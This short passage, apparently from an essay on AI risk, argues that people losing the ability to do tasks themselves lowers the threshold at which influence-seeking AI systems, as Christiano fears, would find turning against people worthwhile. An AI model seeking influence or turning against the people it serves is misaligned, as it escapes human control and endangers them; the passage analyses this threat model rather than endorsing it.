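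The two processes could also happen together. Each time people lose the ability to do a task themselves, fewer AI systems have to fail before people cannot survive the loss. If some of those systems seek influence, as Christiano fears, a smaller shock is enough to make turning against people worthwhile, even though the systems themselves have not changed.
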